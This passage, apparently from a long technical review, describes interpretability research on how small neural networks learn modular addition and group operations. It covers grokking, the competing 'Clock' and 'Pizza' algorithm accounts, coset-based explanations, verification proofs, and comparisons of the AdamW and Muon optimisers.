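Their other runs show how much the three phases depend on the training configuration. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the table did not generalise within 40,000 updates. Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and with 60% or more, training and held-out loss fell together. For addition modulo 53, a weight decay of 1 was too weak, but 5 worked. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 30% of the much larger table generalised without delay. Nanda and colleagues explain this by arguing that a memorised solution becomes more complex as the number of training pairs grows, while the general rule does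 not.

Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network did not grok, and excluded loss did not rise. These runs don't show that weight decay is essential, because they were short compared with the million-update division run in which Power and colleagues' network generalised without it. Penalising the sum of absolute weights never led to grokking here, although it helped Pearce and colleagues' network on the thirty-bit parity task. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the rotation method has to spread it over many.

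### How many imprecise neurons give a precise answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of a simpler network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The network has no attention layer and instead adds the representations of x and y, passes the sum through 512 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each answer j. They used addition modulo 23 and, for most experiments, trained on the whole addition table, which made the weights easier to interpret.

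Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave, and its output weights formed another wave of the same frequency. If the input wave's phase (how far it is shifted along the number line) was φ, the output wave's phase was almost exactly 2φ.

The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The neuron receives cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ). Squaring this produces, among other terms, a wave in x + y with phase 2φ, which the output weights have to match. The neuron's contribution to the score of answer j is then proportional to

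cos²(w(x − y)/2) · [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The term cos(w(x + y − j)) is the score from the rotation method. The other two terms in the brackets are errors that depend on φ, so a single neuron often gives a wrong answer the highest score. But at each frequency the neurons' phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the errors cancelled when the readout summed them. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

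The factor in front of the brackets is close to zero when x and y lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, so neurons of that frequency then contribute almost nothing. An even spread of phases can't fix this. Other frequencies have to make up for it, which they can do because they place the same two numbers at different angles. Even with every frequency present, the factor leaves false peaks at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer 2 gets a score of 2.5 in suitable units. The answers 3 and 1, which are twice 5 and twice 4, get 0.75 each, and the other four get −1. The correct answer always scores at least p/4 higher than any other in these units, and larger weights turn this lead into near certainty.

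The trained networks used ReLU, not squares. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and an even spread of phases also cancels the x/2 term. To test whether the simplification was fair, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without further training. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4%, chance level for 23 possible answers.

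All 11 possible frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons, whereas the transformer modulo 113 used five out of 56. Separately, He et al. found that using every frequency with evenly spread phases gave the right answer the largest lead for a given number of neurons. A network can evidently work with fewer frequencies, but the lead is then smaller.

### Why each neuron ends up with one frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain waves of every frequency. For each frequency, let α and β be the size of the wave in the input and output weights, and let D be the mismatch between the phases, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all the weights are small, the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all answers, so the neurons hardly affect each other. The waves within one neuron also grow independently. If the neuron squares its input, they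 follow

dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p·(4β − α²/β)·sin D

A wave grows fastest when its phases match. A badly mismatched wave shrinks at first, while its phases turn towards each other, so it starts growing later. Growth also speeds up as the wave gets larger, as it did for the relevant weights in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network. Suppose two waves have perfectly matched phases, α is √2 times β in both (a ratio the equations preserve), and one wave starts 10% larger. The larger wave then grows a hundredfold in the time the smaller one grows tenfold.

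A small initial advantage therefore decides which frequency dominates the neuron, which He et al. call a lottery ticket mechanism. This mechanism also fits the finding that different seeds lead to different key frequencies in the transformer. The proof assumes that neurons square their input, that the starting weights are very small, and that the network trains on the whole table. It describes only the early stage of training. The evidence for ReLU networks is mostly experimental.

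To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2. Because the network adds its two inputs, it can't distinguish x + y from y + x. Pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders therefore counted twice, and the network learned them first. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero, and it memorised them only afterwards. Once it had memorised the whole training set, the network could also correctly answer held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, which make up about 72% of held-out pairs on average. It failed on pairs it had seen in neither order.

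By then each neuron had a leading frequency, but the others were still present and distorted its output. In the next stage, each neuron's leading wave kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and held-out loss dropped sharply. From about update 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly raised held-out accuracy towards 100%. The stages differ somewhat from those in the transformer, where the total size of the weights was already falling well before held-out loss dropped. In both networks, though, held-out loss dropped while weight decay was removing what remained from memorisation.

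### Attention heads that sort sequences into groups

The networks described so far add two numbers. In sparse modular addition, the network sees a longer sequence and has to add only some of its tokens. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024), in *Clustering Head*, used sequences of 12 tokens, five of which count toward the sum, with a modulus of 2 or 3. With a modulus of 2, the task is sparse parity. They gave each token only two coordinates, so they could plot what every layer did throughout training.

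The transformers developed attention circuits that the researchers call clustering heads. These heads learn to ignore changes to a sequence that don't affect the answer, such as replacing an irrelevant token or swapping two relevant ones. A head that ignores all such changes sorts the 4,096 possible sequences of bits into six groups, one for each possible number of 1s among the five relevant tokens. The later layers then only need to map each group to its answer.

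The version of *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* presented in 2026 reports that gradient descent produces these heads on its own, and that learning took place in two stages. The loss sometimes spiked during training, which the study attributes to normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values inside the network and can make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights. The earlier version also found that the starting weights and the order of the training examples affected how the heads developed.

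Sorting works well here because the modulus is small. For two numbers modulo 113, ignoring order would still leave 6,441 groups, and the network would have to learn the answer for each. Clustering heads explain how a transformer can select and pool the relevant tokens, but with a large modulus the transformer would still need a method such as rotation to add the numbers.

### A lookup table that passes the Fourier test

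Part of the evidence for the rotation method comes from Fourier filtering, which deletes some Fourier components and checks whether the rest still give the right answers. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, show that such a filter can itself supply the answer. Their paper is mainly about networks that lose their accuracy again after grokking, but the objection applies to Fourier filtering in general.

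The filter they examine keeps every wave that depends only on a + b, together with the constant. Mathematically, this is the same as replacing the network's output h for each pair by an average:

filtered h(a, b) = (1/p) · [h(a, b) + h(a + 1, b − 1) + … + h(a + p − 1, b − p + 1)]

All the pairs in this average have the same sum. Modulo 7, for example, the filtered output for 5 + 4 is the average over (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 6), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 3). A lookup table might store the right answer for (1, 1) and (3, 6), because they were in the training set, and output zeros for the other five. The average then gives the answer 2 a score of 2/7 and every other answer zero, so the filtered table gets 5 + 4 right even though the original table has no answer stored for that pair.

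Janati and colleagues built such tables for addition modulo 113 from five random training sets, each with 30% of the pairs. The tables gave the correct sum for fewer than 1% of the held-out pairs before filtering and for all of them afterwards. A training set of this size is practically certain to contain every sum at least once, which is enough.

Nanda and colleagues kept only a few frequencies, which makes the test harder for an ordinary lookup table. With five frequencies, such a table had a held-out accuracy of between 24 and 87%, depending on the training set and the frequencies chosen. But Janati and colleagues also built a table that stores larger values for sums with fewer training pairs. After filtering, this table answered every pair correctly with any single frequency plus the constant, so keeping fewer frequencies doesn't rule out memorisation.

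This makes restricted loss a less reliable way to tell when a network learned the rule. In one run by Janati and colleagues, filtered accuracy was 95% at a checkpoint where the network itself answered 0.3% of held-out pairs correctly. The network might already have had a general algorithm, hidden by memorised answers, or the filter might have produced the high accuracy by pooling those answers. A falling restricted loss is ambiguous in the same way. However, restricted loss stayed high throughout memorisation in the 2023 network, so the filter doesn't make every memorising network look good. The result that neurons work when limited to waves of a + b is weaker evidence for the same reason.

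Excluded loss is more reliable. When Janati and colleagues removed all the waves of a + b from their lookup tables, the tables still gave the right answer for every training pair. A pure memoriser of this kind would therefore keep its training accuracy under the deletion that defines excluded loss, so the rise in excluded loss during circuit formation is still evidence that the network had begun to answer the training pairs in a different way. Low held-out accuracy after the deletion doesn't show this, because the lookup tables also scored 0% on held-out pairs.

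The test with the ten directions also remains valid, because it changes the neurons' combined output for each pair separately, so no information can pass from a training pair to a held-out one. The periodic weights and the phases and frequencies that He and colleagues read from individual neurons don't depend on filtering either. The match between the raw scores and five waves of a + b − c is also hard to explain by memorisation. The waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's scores, whereas five frequencies would account for less than 3% in an ordinary lookup table with 30% of the pairs.

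Janati and colleagues used two further tests that a lookup table fails. In the first, they averaged outputs only over held-out pairs with the same sum, excluding the pair being tested. A lookup table then produces only zeros, while five networks that had grokked still scored 98 to 100%. The networks' outputs for unseen pairs therefore contained information about the sum, although the test itself uses the correct sums to group the pairs.

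In the other test, which involves no averaging, they trained a new readout on the values that enter the original one, using only the training pairs, and tested it on held-out pairs. It scored at most 1.1% while the networks were still memorising and at least 99.4% after they had generalised. By then, the layers before the readout had arranged even held-out pairs by their sum. The test can't show whether they did so by rotation, because that requires examining the weights and neurons.

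## Different algorithms for the same arithmetic

Two networks can both place numbers on a circle, answer every sum correctly and still combine the numbers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Clock and the Pizza* for one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Another had constant attention, so it always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first used the rotation method, which they named the Clock, and the second used a new method, the Pizza. Other researchers have since argued that the two methods are the same algorithm.

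### The Clock and the Pizza

Both methods place each number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The Clock multiplies these coordinates to find the angle of the sum, then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

Constant attention can't multiply the coordinates, but it can average the two points:

x = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2

y = (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2

This midpoint usually lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one straight line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

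To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, regardless of which side of the centre it is. Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons can compute them because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues give this version:

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

score of c = u·cos(wc) + v·sin(wc)

Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the score is approximately

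|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), which gives u = −0.14 and v = 0.79. The sum 3 + 6 has the same answer, but its midpoint is (−0.14, −0.17), much closer to the centre.

| Answer | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 5 + 4 | Pizza, 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
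| 0 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.74 | −0.18 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.18 |

The Pizza gets both sums right, but its lead for 3 + 6 is only a quarter as large as for the other sum, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle. With an even modulus, a single Pizza can fail completely. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The attention-free network that He and colleagues analysed has the same weakness.

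### Tests that separate them

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how an answer's score changes when each number's representation is moved slightly. In the Pizza method, the two effects are identical because the score depends only on the midpoint of the two representations. In the Clock method, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is, so the two effects generally differ. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

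The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for nearly all the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues treat values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

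When the table of number representations was reduced to a single circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero for some differences between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while the network with ordinary attention answered everything correctly.

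The network with constant attention was thus running several Pizzas in parallel, and these compensate for one another as the different frequencies do in He and colleagues' network. Each of the three main circles also had a companion with twice its frequency, which contributed

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When two numbers are opposite on the main circle, −cos(w(a − b)) is 1, so the companion supports the correct answer where the main Pizza gives no information. But removing all three companions from the finished network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions mattered more early in training, before weight decay reduced their role.

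### Attention strength and width

To see what decides between the methods, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

attention used = r × learned attention + (1 − r) × constant attention

They varied r from 0 to 1 and the network's width from 32 to 512. Networks learned Pizzas at low values of r and Clocks at high values, with a sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards higher values of r. They attribute this to wider networks having more powerful linear layers, while each attention head still only sets the proportions in which it mixes the numbers. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza even with fully learned attention.

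A single network could use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The algorithm can also change during training. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which gradually disappeared.

However, this map of the two methods includes only the networks whose number representations formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others represented the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

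### One template for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, 38 is the only number below 66 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 11.

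Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 can recognise cosets exactly because its wave repeats every six numbers, taking the same value at 2, 8, 14 and so on. Modulo 59, there are no such repeats because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency.

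For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2, which lies next to 1 and 3 on the circle for k = 1, next to 5 and 6 for k = 2, and next to 0 and 4 for k = 3. The three approximate cosets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 5, 6} and {0, 2, 4} share only 2. On this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the readout selects the number that the groups jointly support.

A few frequencies are enough even for a large modulus. If the scores are a sum of m Clock waves with random frequencies, and

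m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then the correct answer modulo n leads every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for a modulus of 5,900.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, as the theorem suggests. They could usually replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves in a and b without losing accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b.

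McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. Networks trained modulo 66 did favour frequencies that give exact cosets, but many learned only one such frequency, and its neurons behaved no differently from the rest. This led the researchers to the approximate version.

The two sides mean different things by "the same algorithm". Zhong and colleagues require two networks to combine the numbers by the same operation, so they count multiplying and taking absolute values as different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues require only that both networks narrow the answer down through approximate cosets. They treat how the neurons do this as an implementation detail, just as breadth-first search is the same algorithm however a program stores its queue.

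Both descriptions can be correct. The template predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but not which sums it is most likely to get wrong, because the scores in the theorem leave out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Predicting those errors requires knowing whether the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

### Does the Clock occur at all?

Later work by an overlapping team challenges the evidence for two methods directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined all the neurons of one frequency together. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as

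cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the group as a whole holds only the sum of the two points on the circle, which contains the same information as the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group keeps the two numbers separate, and the plot forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

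Across hundreds of trained networks, constant attention, ordinary attention and a plain MLP that adds the two representations all mostly produced the disc. Only an MLP that received the two representations side by side produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also regard the disc as a flattened torus, so in their view all four designs belong to the same family.

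They judge sameness by the shape that a group of neurons forms, which shows where the network places actual pairs of numbers. Gradient symmetry instead measures what would happen if a number moved slightly from its usual place. Two networks can therefore form the same shape and still differ in their gradients, as Zhong and colleagues found. The new networks were also trained with far weaker weight decay than those from 2023, so the downloaded network is the more direct challenge. That network shows that ordinary attention and circular representations are not enough to identify a Clock.

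### The same dispute over reorderings

A similar disagreement arose over another of Power and colleagues' tasks, in which the network combines two of the 120 reorderings of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve this by multiplying matrices.

Their explanation uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering a so that ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm has three steps:

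1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score trace(ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹)), where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and c⁻¹ undoes c.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

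In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the final scores. One assigns each reordering +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other, the standard representation, assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. When they kept only the part of the scores that these two representations explained, the held-out loss fell by 70%.

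"A Toy Model of Universality" found the same kind of solution in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, which are mathematical systems for combining elements, such as modular addition. However, which matrix representations the networks used, and how many, varied between random seeds. The paper calls this weak universality, where networks share a family of algorithms. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same features and circuits. The multiplication step was the least well explained. In the neurons associated with the 4 × 4 matrices, the product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, while the two inputs separately accounted for 77%.

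In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. One example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

Suppose a neuron checks whether two reorderings together move the object in place 1 to place 5. The reordering done first moves that object to some place i, and the other moves the object in some place j to place 5, so together they make this move exactly when i = j. The neuron assigns the five possible values of i the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the values of j the same numbers with opposite signs, so the total is zero exactly when i and j match. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, but a partner neuron with all signs reversed detects them.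 The results for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are together enough to identify any reordering.

If this account is right, the network should work better with |x| in place of ReLU, since each neuron could then detect both positive and negative totals. In 128 networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did not reduce it. Stander and colleagues also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the +1 and −1 values. They showed that counting shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the traces, so much of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs equally well.

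### A proof as a test of understanding

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that explains both sets of observations. In the standard representation, the 4 × 4 matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors just as the reorderings shuffle the five objects. Each neuron's input weights come from projecting such a set of vectors onto one direction. The weights therefore fit a single representation and are constant on cosets.

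Their account also explains how the neurons work together. A circuit needs neurons for every pair of vectors, which means at least 25 for a set of five. This explains why networks in the earlier work learned the standard representation more often than another that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other one needs ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the real network. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. Because the idealised network is symmetric, the program only has to check it on one input pair, so a good explanation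 makes the proof faster than trying all 14,400 pairs.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks with no guarantee deviated from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. A proof based only on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though the team cautions that it may have translated that account too pessimistically.

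The result also weakens the experimental support for the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests doesn't establish the mechanism. As with the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, an explanation can fit many correct observations and still leave part of the computation undetermined.

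McCracken and colleagues cite the coset findings to support a broader conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition themselves. The proofs for reorderings suggest that finding cosets in the neurons would not be enough to confirm that networks trained on different groups share a complete algorithm.

### Multiplication in the right order

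Networks can also appear to use different algorithms because researchers describe them in unsuitable coordinates. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, studies from 2024 had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, so multiplication seemed to need a method that was harder to interpret than the one for addition. This apparent difference disappeared once each number was written as a power of 3 and the numbers were sorted by exponent.

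The exponent of a number is its discrete logarithm. This table compares the same trained network in both orders:

| Measurement | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Concentration of the frequencies (0 = evenly spread, 1 = fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Because 56 is half of 112, the number of possible exponents, that frequency only records whether the exponent is even or odd.

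The order comes from the mathematics of the task, which matters because a researcher who tried enough orders might find one that makes almost any weights look tidy. Forty-seven other numbers could replace 3 as the base modulo 113, but changing the base only renumbers the frequencies and leaves the pattern equally sparse. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) had also predicted the arrangement a few months earlier from the structure of multiplication.

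The pattern appeared for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Across different seeds for modulus 113, it appeared in about 80% of networks. This shows that the networks represent numbers by their exponents, but not how they add those exponents. A Pizza would also produce periodic representations and neurons tuned to one frequency, so these measurements don't justify the name "Clock". Calculating gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance with exponents in place of the numbers would be a more direct test.

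## Changing the optimiser: AdamW and Muon compared

Zhong and colleagues changed how a network adds by changing its attention. Researchers can also keep the network and task fixed and change only the optimiser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Muon as the first serious rival to AdamW. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and the developers of GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have since used it to pretrain large language models. On small arithmetic tasks, networks trained with Muon often reach high held-out accuracy sooner than those trained with AdamW, but some Muon-trained networks lose that accuracy later in training.

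### What Muon does to a weight matrix

AdamW rescales the step of each weight separately, whereas Muon handles a whole weight matrix at once. Muon keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, the momentum matrix B. Like Egalitarian Gradient Descent, it splits the matrix into directions and sets every non-zero strength to 1, which is called orthogonalisation. It then moves the weights by the result:

new W = W − η·γ·(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

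Each product uvᵀ is one direction of B, η is the learning rate, and γ is a scale factor that depends on the matrix's shape. Weight decay works as in AdamW.

Suppose B has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It is the sum of a strong direction, which is 9 times a matrix with ½ in every entry, and a weak one, which is 1 times a matrix with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere.

| | Top row | Bottom row | Strengths of the two directions |
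|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum matrix | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 9 and 1 |
| AdamW's step, if this is the first gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon's step | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |

AdamW's first step divides each gradient entry by its own size, so all four entries become 1 and the weak direction disappears. Muon's step moves the weights equally far along the strong and weak directions.

Computing the directions exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication. It starts from X, which is B divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each round then replaces X with

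3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

Janati and colleagues use these coefficients and five rounds. In the example, the strengths start at 0.99 and 0.11. After one round they are 0.71 and 0.37, so one is still almost twice as large as the other. After five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.75, roughly equal, though neither is exactly 1.

Muon's step hardly shrinks when the gradient does, because the strengths end up near 1 whatever their original size. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) studied an exact version of this update without momentum in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, and the network kept answering every training pair correctly. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

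A "Muon run" usually uses two optimisers. Muon trains only the matrices in the hidden layers, while AdamW trains the readout and the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. In Janati and colleagues' one-layer transformer, Muon trained 196,608 of the 226,048 parameters.

### Which ingredient speeds up grokking

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) were the first to report the speed-up, in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*. They trained transformers on parity and on several operations modulo 97, including addition, division and greatest common divisors. For each run, they recorded the first epoch (pass through the training data) in which held-out accuracy reached at least 95%. On average, this was epoch 153 with AdamW and epoch 103 with Muon.

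Tveit and colleagues gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay, but they report neither the learning rates nor the number of seeds. They also trained on 80% of the table for addition and division. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without delay when trained on 60% or more of the addition table, so part of the difference between the optimisers may be in ordinary learning speed rather than grokking.

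Tveit and colleagues credited both orthogonalisation and control of the size of each update. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, separated orthogonalisation from the scale factor γ by switching each on or off. He trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with five seeds and a learning rate of 0.001. The first-crossing step is when held-out accuracy first reaches 95%, and the sustained step is when it reaches 95% and stays at or above that level for the rest of the run.

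| Version | Orthogonalisation | Scale factor | First crossing | Sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | yes | yes | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| No scale factor | yes | no | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| No orthogonalisation | no | yes | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | – | – | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Removing orthogonalisation eliminated Muon's advantage over AdamW and made the timing vary widely between seeds. Removing the scale factor γ made no significant difference, so γ is not responsible for the speed-up, but the experiment doesn't test other ways of limiting the size of a weight matrix.

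### Reaching 95% and staying there

The ranking can change with the measure. Wang tried a version of Muon with a single Newton–Schulz round and no scale factor. Over eight seeds, it first reached 95% accuracy after 1,395 updates on average, compared with 1,750 for full Muon. But in six of the eight runs, accuracy later fell to as low as 23 to 38%. Its sustained step was 3,800, while full Muon's was still 1,750. Wang suspects that incomplete orthogonalisation lets the weights drift away from the general solution, though he did not test this directly.

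The learning rate matters too. Wang repeated the comparison at three rates with four seeds each:

| Learning rate | AdamW, first crossing | Muon, first crossing | AdamW, sustained | Muon, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 seeds) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

Muon led on the sustained measure at every learning rate. On first crossing, its lead disappeared at the highest rate, which was the fastest for both optimisers.

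At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon first crossed 95% at step 1,856 both here and in the main experiment, but its sustained step was 4,744 here and 1,856 in the main experiment. The length of the runs may explain the difference, because a longer run has more chances to dip below 95% again, which raises the sustained step.

On subtraction, the order reversed and AdamW was faster. It first reached 95% after 5,850 updates, while full Muon took 8,925 and failed on one of its five seeds. Wang attributes this to the scale factor and writes that the versions of Muon without it were faster than both optimisers. His figures support this only for the version with a single Newton–Schulz round, which needed 5,040 updates. The version with five rounds needed 6,230, so it was faster than full Muon but slower than AdamW. The scale factor is therefore harmless on addition but apparently harmful on subtraction.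 It acts like a higher learning rate for layers with more outputs than inputs, and equals 2 for a layer with 128 inputs and 512 outputs.

### A more even Fourier spectrum

Wang also examined the embeddings at the point of grokking. AdamW concentrated their power in a few frequencies, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, while Muon spread it almost evenly. He measured the concentration with the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the power. An even spread over the 48 frequencies modulo 97 would give 0.021. The final values were 0.022 for Muon and 0.085 for AdamW.

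These numbers don't show that the networks learned different algorithms. Wang calls the measure a coarse proxy because it averages over the whole embedding. In the network that He and colleagues analysed, each neuron has a single frequency, but an average over the whole network could still look even.

An even spectrum could also mean that the embeddings had learned little. To rule this out, Wang showed that they changed by roughly 100% of their original size with both optimisers. But weight decay alone could produce nearly as large a change by shrinking the starting values almost to zero, which would leave their spectrum unchanged. AdamW trained the embeddings in every version, so any effect of Muon on them is indirect.

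Janati and colleagues found a similar contrast in the features, the values that enter the readout. They measured the power of waves in both input numbers, which form 6,384 frequency pairs modulo 113. The power was spread over the equivalent of 326 equally strong pairs with Muon and five with AdamW. When they removed orthogonalisation and the normalisation that precedes it from Muon, the number fell to four. Waves of a + b held 91% of the power with AdamW but 28% with Muon, which means that much of what the Muon networks computed did not depend on the sum alone. This makes it more likely that the optimiser changes the representation, but how the Muon networks add is still unknown.

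### Accuracy lost after grokking

In Wang's main experiment, full Muon kept its accuracy better than AdamW. Janati and colleagues found the opposite over 100,000 updates, training on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They dated grokking to the first of five consecutive checks, 100 updates apart, with at least 95% held-out accuracy. All nine Muon settings they tried grokked, but all later fell below 95%. Seven of the eleven AdamW settings grokked, and four of those later fell below 95%.

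Each optimiser was then run at one setting with five seeds. Every Muon run fell below 95% at between 137 and 321 of the later checks, and the lowest value was 16%. Four of the five AdamW runs also fell below 95%, but only at one or two checks each.

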